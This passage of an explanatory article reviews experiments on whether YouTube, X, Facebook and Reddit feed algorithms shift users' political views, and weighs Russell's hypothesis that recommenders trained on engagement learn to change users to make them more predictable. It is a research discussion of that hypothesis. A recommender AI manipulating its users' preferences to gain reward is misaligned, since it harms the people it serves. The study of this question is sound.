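In the first three experiments, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations drawn from YouTube's own. In the balanced version, two agreed with the last video and two opposed it, while in the slanted version, three agreed and one opposed. Participants spent about 23 minutes on the site and answered questions about the policy a week before and immediately afterwards.

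With the slanted version, liberals picked liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with the balanced version, and conservatives picked them 12 points less often. Choosing at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so most of this change probably comes from which videos were on offer.

The experiments hardly changed people's opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), almost every effect was indistinguishable from zero, though the experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions, both in the same minimum wage experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The fourth experiment, which assigned people to fixed sequences of videos, some of which grew steadily more extreme, found no substantial effect either.

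Liu and colleagues also examined the recommendations they had collected from YouTube itself. On average, YouTube followed extreme videos with recommendations for slightly more moderate ones, which we wouldn't expect if it were pushing people to extremes. But they collected the recommendations after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so earlier versions may have behaved differently.

Twenty-three minutes is long for this kind of experiment, though very short compared with years of daily use. In a review of comparable studies from the previous decade, Liu and colleagues found a median exposure of 101 seconds. They say they can't rule out slow effects, or strong effects on a small number of susceptible people. Strong effects on a few people matter for personalised systems, as the chatbot experiments with a few susceptible simulated users showed.

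### Switching a real feed on and off

Earlier field experiments had found little effect on users. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. The users' political attitudes didn't detectably change.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the obvious interpretation of that result. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the experiment measured the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

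The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
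| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. That is enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

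Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news media, and some people then followed conservative activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was switched off, so the activists' posts appeared in their chronological feeds. Finding no change after switching an algorithm off is therefore weak evidence that it never had an effect.

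This is the best evidence so far for the first condition, because a deployed feed changed what people said they believed. It fits the rest of Russell's story less well. People moved to the right rather than from the middle to both extremes. Their party loyalties didn't change significantly, and neither did their *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The effect also comes from the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed. They had turned down the default, so they may differ from other users.

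### Six months with other algorithms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested social media feeds designed to reduce hostility. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of each party, a fourth replaced them with ones likely to interest both sides, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

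Across the five algorithms, affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, somewhat less than the drop of about two points in the ten-day experiment on X during the same campaign. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth. Only the algorithm that also demoted outrage and the one that added news had significant effects individually. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

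The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because they couldn't change the feeds on people's phones. That is plausible but untested. The effect they measured is small and came from algorithms that outsiders designed to change people in a particular direction. It shows that the ranking of posts affects how people feel, but not that the platforms' own ranking had pushed them the other way.

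Opinions can move further when people follow the same creators for longer. *How social media creators shape mass politics*, a 2025 field experiment on young American adults, used quizzes with rewards to encourage people to follow five video creators matched to their interests. Those who followed progressive creators became more politically engaged, and their policy views moved to the left. A comparison group followed creators who made almost nothing political. The sustained exposure came from the researchers' incentives rather than from a feed.

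### Whether changed users are worth more

Russell's claim also requires that changing users' opinions increases their engagement, and there is little evidence for that. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. But an algorithmic feed selects engaging posts, so it would raise engagement even among people whose opinions didn't change. To measure the effect of changed opinions separately, the researchers would have had to show both groups the same posts afterwards.

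In the study by Stray and colleagues, alternative rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. These results don't support the idea that more hostile users are always more profitable. The figures also combine two effects, because the new rankings changed both the posts users saw and the users themselves. Polarization shifted by only 0.027 standard deviations, so the effect of the change in users on active time was probably too small to detect.

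Slanted recommendations didn't reliably increase viewing time in the YouTube-style experiments either. They increased it by 7.3 minutes in one group of moderates and reduced it by 4.9 minutes in another. In the experiment with video creators, the political mix of everything else participants watched didn't change significantly, although their policy views did.

An audit of X suggests that a feed can profit from people's reactions without changing what they value. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They asked the users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label the values each post expressed.

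Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well (average rank correlation 0.30), but posts that the algorithm favoured had a slight negative correlation with those values (−0.15). The mismatch was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. In code that X published in 2023, the algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts to argue with, and reply to those too. The researchers haven't tested this loop, and their evidence on individual engagement comes from only 149 people. If they are right, this supports the sceptics, because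 the feed would be rewarded for a habit the user already had, and the user's stated values need not change.

None of these studies tests the fourth condition. They compare feeds, but the claim is about why training produced the feed. Testing that would require retraining the recommender with its influence on users removed.

### Why outsiders can't complete the test

Measurement is difficult partly because tastes can't be observed directly, and survey questions about immigration or gun control are a poor substitute. A better test would offer everyone the same neutral selection of items before and after the experiment and check whether their choices had become easier to predict. An outside researcher could do this on a copy of a site, like the one Liu and colleagues built, but it is much harder to do on the real site.

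Another limitation is that the experiments described here lasted only from minutes to six months, and keeping people in them is hard. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, although they found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. Most participants had also used the platforms for years. If a feed affects people mostly when they are new to it, as the asymmetry on X may indicate, an experiment on long-time users will miss most of the effect.

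Studies of real users also lack an untouched population for comparison. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the supply of information for everybody. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who learned to write for the algorithm. An experiment that moves a few thousand users from one feed to another compares two groups in the same altered environment, so it misses this effect. The effect could be large even if each feed changed its readers very little.

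The last obstacle is that researchers lack access to training. They can use a browser extension to reorder posts, but not to retrain the system that chose them. The code that X published gives the weights on different kinds of engagement. To establish the fourth condition, researchers would also need to know over what time horizon the system was optimised, which earlier versions it was compared with, and which results decided the version to keep.

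Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers the non-public data they need to study systemic risks in the EU. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. Researchers can request data on what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of a company's own live tests.

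Those tests are probably the most useful part. Suppose a platform once gave some users a ranking model optimised for the next click, and others a model optimised for clicks over the following month. If it later moved both groups to the same feed, researchers could check whether the second group had become easier to predict, and whether that had helped its model outperform the other. This would test the first three conditions and part of the fourth. But the law only gives access to existing data, so if no platform has run a suitable test and kept the records, researchers can't use the law to require one.

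Researchers could instead run the recommender themselves. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) is about experiments on open social networks, where researchers don't depend on a company to change the feed. On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed that other users can subscribe to. A research group could train two versions of a feed, one with a long horizon and one without, assign volunteers to them at random, and later retrain the long-horizon version on a model of users whose tastes never change. The volunteers would be few and unusual, and they would keep reading other feeds. But the researchers would control the training, which no experiment on a commercial feed has yet allowed.
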